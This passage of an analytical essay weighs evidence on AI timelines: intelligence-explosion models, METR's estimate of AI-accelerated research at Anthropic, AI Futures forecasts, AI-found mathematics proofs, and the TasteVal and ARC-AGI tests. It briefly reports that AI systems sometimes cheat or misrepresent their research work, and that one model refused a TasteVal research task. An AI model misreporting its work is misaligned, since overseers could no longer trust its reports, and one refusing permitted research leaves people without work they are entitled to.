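A rough calculation gives a similar date. A three-month project is about 500 hours of work, which is 7.3 doublings above the 3.1 hours that the best system reached in early May 2026. At three months per doubling, that would take 22 months, until about March 2028. At the older rate of seven months per doubling, it would take until the summer of 2030.

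Both dates depend on the assumption that a three-month project differs from a three-hour task only in length. But the goal of a three-hour task has usually been stated, while a researcher three weeks into a project may discover that the original question was the wrong one. Simon's distinction between a single chess move and a whole game applies here too.

### How automated research could speed itself up

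Figures from one company, Anthropic, suggest that AI is quickly taking over AI research. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code there rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

AI can also run a small research project from start to finish. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that comes up with ideas, runs experiments, writes the paper and reviews it. One of its papers passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, though workshops can have lower standards than the main conference. But Chan and colleagues note that AI systems sometimes cheat or misrepresent their work, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging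 problems that experienced people can solve in hours or days.

If AI could eventually do all of this research as well as an expert, OpenAI's computing power could support the equivalent of about 20 million researchers. The company has enough to generate about 10^13 tokens (small pieces of text) a day, and in one set of tests a model used about 500,000 tokens on tasks lasting up to a working day. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error either way, and they assume that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's.

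These researchers would improve the software they run on. Better software would mean more or better researchers, who would improve it even faster. Chan and colleagues call this an "intelligence explosion" if it compresses years of progress into months or less.

The loop speeds up only if better software adds research effort faster than new ideas get harder to find. In the paper's model, the growth rate of software quality, A, is proportional to A^(λ − β). Here λ measures how much extra research effort helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Everything depends on the ratio λ/β, which the paper calls r. If the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of the current rate, then:

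- with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so that r is about 1.4, the next two doublings take 3.4 and 2.6 months, and after about 17 months progress is more than ten times as fast as it is today;
- with r = 1, every doubling takes 4.5 months;
- with λ = 0.7 and β = 1, so that r = 0.7, the next two doublings take 5.5 and 6.8 months, and progress fades.

The values of λ and β in the first case are averages of the central estimates from three areas of AI research. But in two of those areas, the 90% range for r extends well below 1. The estimates also come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from hardware. However, the estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which biases them in the other direction.

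Chan and colleagues also list obstacles that this calculation leaves out. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and if larger models require proportionally larger experiments, the limited data available suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion. Training a leading model can take three months or more. Some tasks may stay hard to automate, and a few could hold up the rest. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the other 10% at their usual speed, research would go only ten times faster.

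The paper finds a coherent route to an intelligence explosion that fits the evidence, but concludes that the productivity gains from AI had not yet reached the level needed to start one.

### How much AI speeds up research now

METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the effect from inside a company in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current speed-up.

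These figures are the best evidence so far that AI is taking over AI research, but they depend heavily on how the data are analyzed. Other reasonable methods give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

METR's main estimate also covers only well-specified tasks. A skeptic can accept that Anthropic's models are improving at these tasks twice as fast as before and still argue that the improvement is limited to the narrow skills of an "idiot savant."

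Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, goes further than METR did. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thinks Anthropic has already passed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is a doubling of the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. The acceleration compounds only when r is above 1 and none of the other obstacles prevents it.

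By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of its models released a month earlier, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but people remained involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed the model's above-trend score to more computing power and organizational investment.

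On November 29, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) defines the term as AI helping scientists design, train, debug and improve its successors. This loose definition makes the two statements easier to reconcile. AI could contribute a great deal to each new model without speeding up progress, if progress would otherwise have slowed as the easy improvements ran out. The situation may also have changed between October and late November, or Kavukcuoglu may have been more enthusiastic in an interview than the company's engineers were in a safety report.

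The October finding deserves more weight than the interview because it addresses the rate of progress directly. It shows that AI can write most of a company's code without making its research noticeably faster, which weakens any argument that infers an intelligence explosion from automated coding alone. It does not contradict METR's estimate for Anthropic, since the two companies may use AI differently and the two results measure different things.

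### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts five days after METR's report came out. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast two milestones:

- A Superhuman AI Researcher is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers working without AI. All the forecasters think this will likely arrive in 2027.
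- Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and can automate all white-collar work. They give it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. The second milestone is a much higher standard for general AI than "roughly the full range" of human intellectual work, so a 50% chance of reaching it within fourteen months is an extreme forecast even among people who expect general AI soon.

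METR's report was the biggest influence. Lifland and colleagues estimate that it implies AI is progressing at 1.7 times its historical rate. A simple calculation gives about the same result, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, for a total of 1.72. Three months earlier, even with their most aggressive model, they had estimated less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026.

They then extrapolated several trends to estimate when the Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive. A simple extrapolation of AI's research judgment gives July or September 2027, the share of research tasks automated at Anthropic gives late 2027, and staff estimates of their own productivity give mid-2028. Their full model gives February 2027 if they keep only the runs that match the 1.7 figure. These methods draw heavily on one company's data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If the total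 speed-up is 1.4, as METR found across all developers, and AI is again responsible for 80% of it, the AI-driven part falls from 1.7 to about 1.3.

The February date is also odd. An observation that a model gave less than a 4% chance is evidence against the model as well as evidence of faster progress. Lifland and colleagues look for errors in their model but reach no strong conclusion, and they warn that they published in a hurry.

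### Why their dates moved later and then earlier

For years, Kokotajlo and Lifland have published their median dates for general AI, so readers can see what changes their minds. The entries up to January 2026 come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, and the last row applies a later shift of about a year and a half.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
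|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027* published) | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The dates moved later during 2025 for several reasons. Kokotajlo was convinced by an argument from Lifland and a colleague about the gap between benchmarks and real work, and suspected that a slowdown in gains from initial training had also shaped his intuitions. Lifland corrected errors in the group's model and accounted for evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. By November, Kokotajlo thought events were running somewhat behind the scenario.

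Several newspapers then reported that the forecasters had pushed back their 2027 date for general AI, but the newspapers were comparing the old most likely year with a new median. These can be years apart when a forecast has a long tail. For example, in August 2026 Lifland gave a 10% chance that AI would be able to replace a company's human programmers by June 2027, a 50% chance by January 2030, and a 90% chance by October 2070.

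In early 2026 the dates started moving earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes this mostly to coding agents. New models were completing longer tasks faster than expected, and one of them, Claude Opus 4.6, impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered his estimate of what an AI would need to manage to fully automate programming, from tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one year.

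Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method in August that shows how much such dates depend on a few guesses. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, that the extra speed was doubling every five months, and that AI could replace the programmers once it made them 20 times as fast. The extra speed would then have to grow from 1 to 19 times their original speed, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so AI could replace them in May 2028. If the extra speed doubles every ten months instead, the date moves to early 2030. If AI had made programmers only 1.04 times as fast, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, the date is spring 2030 with five-month doublings and early 2034 with ten-month doublings.

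The forecasters changed their dates by years within months, but they reported each change and gave reasons, so the changes are not necessarily a sign of bad forecasting. Nearly all the evidence behind them concerned programming and AI research, so the forecasters learned little about whether a machine that automates those fields would soon match experts in other fields.

### Legg and Hassabis

In *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, Constantin (2026) reported in September that DeepMind has said general AI is close. Two of DeepMind's founders have since given dates for its arrival.

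In November 2026 Legg put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). By minimal AGI, he means an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people can typically do. His date has changed little since about fifteen years ago, when he gave Kruel 2028 as his 50% date.

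Legg's 65% is similar to the top of the AI Futures Project's range, but it is for a much lower milestone, a minimal AGI, which might be no better than an ordinary person at law or physics. The AI Futures milestone is a system that beats top experts at virtually everything. Any such system would also be a minimal AGI, so somebody who agreed with Legg would give the AI Futures milestone a lower chance than 65%, perhaps much lower.

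Hassabis expects general AI in two to three years. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* reports that Hassabis defines it as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities and has proposed an "Einstein Test" for it. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) traces the forecast to an interview in The Wall Street Journal Magazine and gives the date as 2028 or perhaps 2029. It adds that DeepMind still has several technical limits to overcome, so Hassabis's timeline depends on researchers overcoming them soon.

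Todd scored company leaders' six-month forecasts and found that they slipped by a factor of one to three. If the same factor applied to forecasts of several years, which nobody has been able to check, Hassabis's two to three years would become two to nine, or roughly 2028 to 2035.

### The reply that nobody has a roadmap

Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026), in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, reject the argument for automated research because AI progress depends on many kinds of improvement, including network design, hardware and data, and any of them could become a bottleneck. Some bottlenecks may be conceptual, since general AI may need breakthroughs in cognitive science that nobody has made. No one, including Chan and colleagues, can give a precise roadmap to general AI, so the optimists are counting on AI to find the way by itself. Its ability to write and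 debug code is hardly evidence that it will. The reply also questions why people who do not know how to build machines more intelligent than themselves should expect the machines they build to know.

Part of this is aimed at a prediction that Chan and colleagues did not make, that AI research would be fully automated by 2028. They tentatively extrapolated that AI would carry out months-long projects by then, and said that full automation within a few years "should be taken seriously".

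The lack of a roadmap is also weaker evidence than it seems. In 2015 nobody could have written down how to build ChatGPT. Two years later, researchers working on translation invented the transformer, the network design that made it possible. Research often finds things nobody could have described in advance. Hattiangadi and colleagues are right that this makes the date highly uncertain. But they also call the expectation of imminent general AI "baseless", and not knowing how long a search will take doesn't justify confidence that it will take a long time.

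Their point about code is much better, and Google DeepMind's October finding supports it. Chan and colleagues count "novel paradigms in AI" among the advances that automated research could produce. But the estimates of r come from data on how the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen. Steady gains in the efficiency of known methods are weak evidence of how often research produces a new one. AI research suits automation partly because it has many clear measures of success, but a missing idea may not improve any of them at first.

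A skeptic could add that the argument may be circular. If machines cannot frame problems, and finding the missing idea requires framing a problem, then machines would need general intelligence to find it. The argument avoids this circularity if people frame the problem and machines do the rest. Suppose the missing idea would take human researchers 30 years to find at the historical pace. If AI makes the search 1.7 times as fast, it takes about 18 years, and if ten times as fast, three years. But METR's estimate was for progress on well-specified tasks, and nobody has measured how much AI speeds up the search for an idea that no one can yet specify.

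## Evidence on whether AI can now frame problems for itself

If the search-space claim is right, a machine starts searching only after people have framed the problem by deciding what it is, how to represent it and what would count as a solution. Fast matrix multiplication is a good test of this because three AI systems worked on it between 2022 and 2026, and people prepared the problem less for each successive system.

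The problem is to find the fewest operations needed to multiply two matrices, which are tables of numbers. The textbook method uses 8 multiplications for a pair of 2-by-2 matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that uses 7. The saving compounds because you can cut a large matrix into four blocks, cut each block into four more, and use his method every time. Doubling the size multiplies the work by 7 instead of 8, so the work for n-by-n matrices grows roughly as n^2.81 instead of n^3. Mathematicians write ω for the smallest exponent that any method can approach. It can't be below 2, because the answer has n² entries, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2.

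### Three attacks on matrix multiplication

DeepMind's AlphaTensor (2022) searched for ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications by playing a single-player game. Its designers represented matrix multiplication as a three-dimensional block of numbers, already a standard description. Each move subtracts a simple pattern that stands for one multiplication, and the goal is to reduce the block to zeros in as few moves as possible. For 4-by-4 matrices, a move consists of three lists of 16 numbers. If each number can take five values, there are 5^48, or about 3.6 × 10^33, possible moves. A neural network learned which moves were worth trying. The system found a method with 47 multiplications, two fewer than applying Strassen's method twice, but it works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

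AlphaTensor fits Roitblat's description perfectly. People turned an open question into a game, and the machine played the game very well.

AlphaEvolve (2025), also from Google DeepMind, redesigned the search procedure itself, which is part of the work Roitblat credits to people. Researchers gave it a starting program that looked for multiplication methods and another program that scored the results. Language models proposed changes to the first program, and the changes that scored well were kept for the next round. It found a method with 48 multiplications for 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers. Some headlines called this the first improvement in 56 years, although Abraham Waksman had published a method with 46 in 1970. Waksman's method works only if a × b equals b × a, which is true of numbers but not of matrices, so it can't be applied repeatedly to the blocks of a larger matrix. AlphaEvolve's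 method can, but it lowers the exponent only from 2.807 to 2.792. Mathematicians using other methods had already brought the upper bound on ω down to about 2.371.

In the fall of 2026 an internal OpenAI model settled the exponent of matrix multiplication. According to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026), the company reported a bound of 2.258 in late September and one of 9/4, or 2.25, on October 2. On November 24 it released a proof that no method can do better. At an exponent of 2.25, doubling the size of the matrices multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 5.2 under the bound that stood before September. These methods are useless in practice because their fixed overhead is enormous.

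| System | What people fixed | What the machine chose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaTensor (2022) | The game, its moves and its scoring | Which moves to make | 47 multiplications instead of 49, if 1 + 1 = 0 |
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | The kind of method to look for, a starting program and the scoring | How the search program should work | 48 multiplications instead of 49, for complex numbers |
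| OpenAI's model (2026) | The question and the rules for counting operations | The line of attack and the intermediate steps | ω is exactly 9/4 |

The decades of work that lowered the bound on the matrix multiplication exponent to 2.371 had mostly refined a technique called the laser method. Pass (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* that the OpenAI proof started instead with the multiplication of polynomials. The proof showed that fast methods must exist but did not construct one. Pass supplied an explicit method within a month, as did Shpilka (2026) in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*.

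Pass's version of the central trick is fairly simple. Suppose you want to multiply one polynomial, A, by several others, P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on. Multiply A by the differences P₁ − zP₂, P₂ − zP₃ and so on instead. If you shift the results suitably and add them up, nearly everything cancels. Only the first and last products survive, with a stretch of zeros between them, and that stretch has room for part of yet another product. In this way c multiplications yield c + 2 results, at the cost of slightly longer inputs. Pass repeats the trick in many variables and gets matrix methods whose exponent comes as close as you like to:

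1.5 × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) ÷ log(1 + 2/c)

With c = 10 this is 2.367, which already beats the laser method. With c = 100 it is 2.261, and as c grows it approaches 2.25.

The lower bound needed a different idea, because Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam showed that arguments of this kind can't get below 9/4 but left open whether another kind could. According to Maier, the November proof supposes that a faster algorithm exists and uses it to repeatedly shrink a type of network that checks whether a list of words contains duplicates. Companion results show that such networks can't shrink past a certain point, so the faster algorithm can't exist. Few people studying the speed of matrix multiplication would think to connect it to finding repeated words. Like the coloring solution to the checkerboard puzzle, the argument proves that something is impossible by describing it in a new way instead of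 trying every candidate.

People still contributed a lot. The model drew on a framework that Strassen published in 1988, and people had to train it on the mathematical literature. But nobody seems to have given it the decisive idea. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that, according to OpenAI, most of the results it released on October 6 came from one prompt to one agent. If the matrix proof was typical of that release, people had little opportunity to steer the model.

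### The Unique Games Conjecture and two other proofs

The October release also contained a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns puzzles with many variables, where each rule links two variables so that the value of one determines the value of the other. Khot conjectured that it is NP-hard to tell puzzles in which some choice of values satisfies nearly every rule from those in which no choice satisfies more than a few. This means that no efficient algorithm can do it unless a very widely held belief in computer science is wrong. If the conjecture is true, the standard approximate solutions to many practical problems are about as good as efficient ones can be.

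Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked toward a proof for many years, read the paper the night it came out. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes her as saying that it "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". A code here is a way of writing information with so much redundancy that a few spot checks will expose a mistake. She said the new code was neither the long code nor the short code, the two that specialists had relied on. These were first impressions of a paper she found almost unreadable without AI help, and she suspects that a more natural code might work. But a computer has checked the proof, and she is well placed to recognize a new construction in this field.

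People were still working on the problem. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone result of their own after hearing rumors of the AI proof.

An earlier proof shows a more modest kind of originality. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among n points on a plane. A suitably scaled square grid gives slightly more than n pairs, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. In May 2026 an OpenAI model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, for some fixed δ above zero. OpenAI says Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, has since shown that δ can be 0.014. Even with δ this small, the advantage over the grid eventually grows without limit as n increases.

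Quanta Magazine (2026) calls this the first historically significant proof from an AI model and says it brought in ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. But the tools were familiar. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* quotes Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematical work, as saying that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". Melanie Matchett Wood, a Harvard mathematician, thinks believing the conjecture was true probably held people back. So the model may have had an advantage partly because it looked for a counterexample.

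For one of the ten proofs it published in August, OpenAI released a document in which the model that found the proof reconstructs its reasoning. The problem is how quickly the chance of winning every round of a game falls when two separated players who share quantum entanglement play many rounds at once. Yuen writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that the proof starts where Yuen's own paper left off. The document states the problem, makes "a leap of intuition" about how to represent a quantum state as part of a larger one, and then uses some exotic calculations to show that the choice works.

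This is close to a record of an insight, but it skips the most interesting part. The model also wrote it afterward, so it may be a tidied version of what happened. Yuen thinks experts in neighboring fields probably knew the techniques, at least collectively.

The Navier–Stokes proof is more famous but less useful as evidence of AI framing problems. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI worked on the problem after learning of a method that he and Levent Alpöge were using on a related one. OpenAI denies this. Until the dispute is resolved, it is hard to say who framed the problem.

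### Has this refuted Roitblat?

Roitblat predicted that current models could not solve insight problems unless people had already solved them. Insight problems are ones that become easy only when they are described in a new way. This prediction was wrong for mathematics. Models have solved problems that had been open for about 10 to 80 years, so they were not repeating anyone's answer.

Blind search doesn't explain the results either. OpenAI put the cost of each of the ten August proofs at less than $2,000 (Willison, 2026), which buys far too little computing to find a long proof by trying possibilities at random. In mathematics, at least, machines now find good framings at a practical cost.

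Roitblat could reply that the models were applying known tools in new places. That is a fair description of the unit-distance result, and perhaps of Yuen's problem. But it also describes Roitblat's own example, the checkerboard puzzle. People who solve it already know about colors and counting, and the hard part is seeing that they are relevant. And if Moshkovitz is right about the new code, the Unique Games proof did more than apply known tools.

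The success rate is a better reason for caution. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. If each group corresponds to one solved problem, the model succeeded about 9% of the time. thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* reports that Noam Brown of OpenAI, discussing the August proofs, said the company had tried other major problems "without success". A 9% success rate on open research problems is very high by human standards, but it still means that the models usually fail to find the framing they need. We know very little about what the failures have in common.

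### The questions and the proof checker

Skeptics still have a better argument, which is that people chose the 4,000 problems and every one came with a clear standard of success. Aaronson, a computer scientist married to Moshkovitz, wrote that everyone who cared about "crisply-stated problems" was now in the same boat. Much intellectual work doesn't consist of such problems.

Formulating a problem can be as valuable as solving it. Khot won one of the highest prizes in theoretical computer science in 2014, largely for formulating the Unique Games Conjecture. The AI system that proved the conjecture 12 years later started from his formulation.

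The point about the proof checker is weaker than it first appears. A checker meets one of Simon's conditions for a well-structured problem, a definite test that a machine can apply, but it gives almost no guidance about how to represent the problem or which idea to try. Submitting random proofs to a checker would show only that they were wrong. A chess program, by contrast, starts with a board, a list of legal moves and a rough score for every position.

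Automatic proof checkers may matter more during training, because a model that practices on a huge number of checked proofs may learn how to find useful representations in mathematics. No automatic check can reward it for noticing that a hospital is pursuing the wrong goal, so skill at framing mathematical problems might not carry over to other subjects. Framing could then be a narrow skill, like a savant's. Even within mathematics, the results are less reliable without a checker. Maier reports that after someone found a sign error, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts that no computer had checked.

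Posing problems is also harder to separate from solving them than the skeptics' reply suggests. To prove the lower bound for matrix multiplication, the model had to define new objects, decide what would be useful to know about them, and prove it. The questions it posed along the way were smaller than "what is ω?", but people had not asked them. So the models can pose questions that help them reach a goal, but proofs of famous conjectures don't show whether they can choose a worthwhile one.

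### Choosing experiments

Machine-learning research has no proof checker, but its results can often be scored. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments on eight open-ended research tasks, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts.

The test separated choosing experiments from programming them. The model under test, called the Researcher, described each experiment in words. A second AI system, the same one in every run, wrote the code, ran the experiment and reported the results. The Researcher then decided what to try next. Each run could use up to 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip.

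Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts with relevant experience, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. At least two attempted each task under the same conditions, without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting the results. The best of these attempts was the baseline for the models on each task. If the best expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a certain score and a model needed 20, the model got a multiplier of 2.

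Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one of the eight tasks, so its average is based on the other seven. Its runs cost an average of $282, including computing, compared with $9,123 for the experts.

This is strong evidence that a model can direct a line of research once somebody has set the goal, but weak evidence about whether it can set the goal itself. Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste as including the ability to pick interesting problems, and they say TasteVal doesn't measure that ability. They also chose tasks with quick, reliable scores, which real research often lacks.

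One side experiment comes much closer to testing whether models can frame problems. For four of the tasks, the researchers hid the scoring method and told the model only that a score existed. The multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Claude Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for the older Opus 4.5. Having to guess what counted as success therefore roughly halved the models' efficiency, though with only four tasks neither drop was statistically significant. The human experts never tried the versions with hidden scores, so we don't know whether their efficiency would have fallen as much.

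In almost every run, the models built their own tests of success. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data for this, and the resulting tests often predicted the real score poorly. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that resembled its guess at the hidden data. Deciding how to measure success is part of framing a problem, and the models did it without anyone telling them how.

To look for new ideas, Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI model sort 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. None contained a component that was missing from the published literature, nor did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. The human experts' submissions contained no such component either. About 72% of them combined published techniques, 20% adjusted a known recipe, and 8% changed the structure of a known technique. The tasks may not require invention, in which case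 they can't show who is capable of it.

The experts were still better at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest of them began by measuring how much scores varied by chance and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 says that the model "remains far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers". This is compatible with the model's TasteVal result, since choosing experiments for a fixed problem is only part of what those scientists and engineers do.

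### Can AI pose questions worth answering?

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether models can judge which research questions are worth the time. They collected 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked models which proposal in each pair was better. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would have agreed 77% of the time.

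With only 92 pairs, a score of 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. The test also measures agreement with researchers rather than accuracy about which project would succeed, so a model with better judgment than the researchers could score badly. But nothing in the results suggests that this happened. This evidence, from August 2026, suggests that models were much worse at judging research proposals than at carrying out research.

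Specialists have so far mostly built on AI's answers. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the unit-distance result has already inspired further work. An AI system also found a mathematical object that an influential 1996 paper had said could not exist. Quanta Magazine quotes one mathematician who expects others to generalize it into a "little bit of a zoo". In both cases, people asked the new questions that the AI's answer raised.

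Computer programs were already posing mathematical questions in the 1980s, when the mathematician Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote Graffiti, which proposed conjectures about graphs, or networks of points and lines. One was that the average distance between two points in a connected graph is never greater than the size of the largest set of points with no lines between them. Fan Chung, a leading graph theorist, proved it in 1988. Other mathematicians, including Erdős, also worked on Graffiti's conjectures.

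Graffiti produced conjectures that specialists took up, but nobody would call it generally intelligent. It compared quantities that people had already defined and discarded conjectures that failed on known examples or added nothing to earlier ones. A skeptic should therefore also want to see a machine introduce a new concept that changes which questions people ask.

A possible example of AI framing a problem for itself came in December 2026, when Alpöge announced solutions to a long list of major problems in number theory and wrote that "the key thing searched for and eventually found was the right definition". Woit (2026), in *The Singularity*, treats the announcement as part of the wave of AI mathematics but could not locate the definition. If an AI system found it, and it works as Alpöge describes, it would be the clearest example yet of a machine supplying a new framing. Until other mathematicians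 can read the definition, they can't tell how much of it was new or how much people directed the search.

### Tests that would separate the two views

TasteVal's hidden-score experiment would be more informative if human experts did it too. If the search-space claim is right, machines should lose far more efficiency than people when nobody tells them what counts as success. If both lose about half, hiding the score makes research harder for everyone, and the result would not show a weakness specific to machines.

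Another test would measure how much a hint helps. Researchers could take problems that people solved after a model's training ended and give them to the model twice, once as stated and once with the decisive idea. If the model solved 60 out of 100 with the idea and 50 without it, it would be finding most of the framings for itself. A drop from 60 to 2 would show that it still depends on people for them. Testers would need to include problems from outside mathematics, where the evidence is thinnest.

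The ability to pose questions takes longer to test. Specialists could choose questions to work on from an unlabeled mix of human and machine questions. Two years later, others could count how many of each kind had led to results that anyone used. Graffiti would probably do badly on this test, because most of its conjectures mattered only to a small group.

The most ambitious proposal is Hassabis's "Einstein Test." Kanchwala reports that a system would be trained only on what people knew in 1911 to see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. By 1911, mathematicians had already worked out how to describe curved spaces, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit was drifting by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory allowed. The date suits the test because physicists still lacked the idea that gravity is the curvature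 of space and time. The test would check a version of Lenat's claim that a program experimenting in a Newtonian world would never discover Einstein's laws.

The test would also be easy to score. Einstein calculated in a 1911 paper that starlight passing the Sun should bend by 0.83 arcseconds. The final theory of general relativity gives about 1.75, and nobody measured the effect until 1919. A system that only repeated the 1911 paper would answer 0.83, while one that derived the full theory would answer 1.75.

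The wording of the prompt would matter. If testers asked for a theory of gravity consistent with special relativity, they would be giving the system Einstein's question, and the test would become another clearly stated problem. A harder version would ask only what is most wrong with current physics, then let the system work on the problem it identifies. Testers would also have to keep later footnotes and misdated books out of the training data, since any of these could reveal the theory.

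A failure would prove little, because much less text survives from before 1911 than a modern model trains on, and the system might not have learned enough. Nearly every physicist alive in 1911 also failed to find general relativity, and no ordinary definition of general AI requires a machine to match Einstein. A success with the open-ended prompt would be far more informative, because the machine would have chosen the question itself and answered it with a new description of gravity.

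## Evidence on whether AI's abilities are still uneven

A machine that passed the Einstein Test could still be a savant if it could not count the coffee mugs on a table. Because the savant critique covers the whole range of a system's abilities, testing the critique means looking for weaknesses, especially on tasks that people find easy and that differ from anything in the system's training.

### The ARC-AGI puzzles

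Chollet built the ARC-AGI tests to compare how efficiently systems learn tasks that neither they nor their developers could prepare for. Each puzzle in the first version, from 2019, shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In an easy puzzle, the rule might be to fill every closed outline with yellow. Every puzzle has a different rule, but the puzzles require only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry.

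For about five years, results on the ARC-AGI test supported the skeptics. Chollet noted in a statement reproduced by Willison (2024) that scores had risen from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. That December, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within the test's $10,000 limit on computing costs, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles, but Chollet thought it could adapt to new tasks in a way that no earlier GPT model could.

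ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025, with puzzles that combine several rules. ARC Prize, the organization Chollet co-founded to run the tests, reports that the top entry in its 2025 competition solved 24% of the puzzles at 20 cents each. By Christmas, a startup called Poetiq had reached 75% on the public puzzles using GPT-5.2, for under $8 each. The Decoder described that as well beyond human level in *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). In November 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 98.5% on the first version and 95.8% on the second.

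### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with turn-based games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of squares in 16 colors and a list of legal actions. Nobody explains what the shapes are, what the actions do or how to win, so the player has to learn by trial and error.

The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people. In an example from *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a person finishes a level in 10 actions and a system takes 100, so the system scores (10/100)², or 1%, for that level. Squaring the ratio heavily penalizes clumsy exploration. A system that finished every level with twice as many actions as people would score only 25%, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean a system failed most of the levels.

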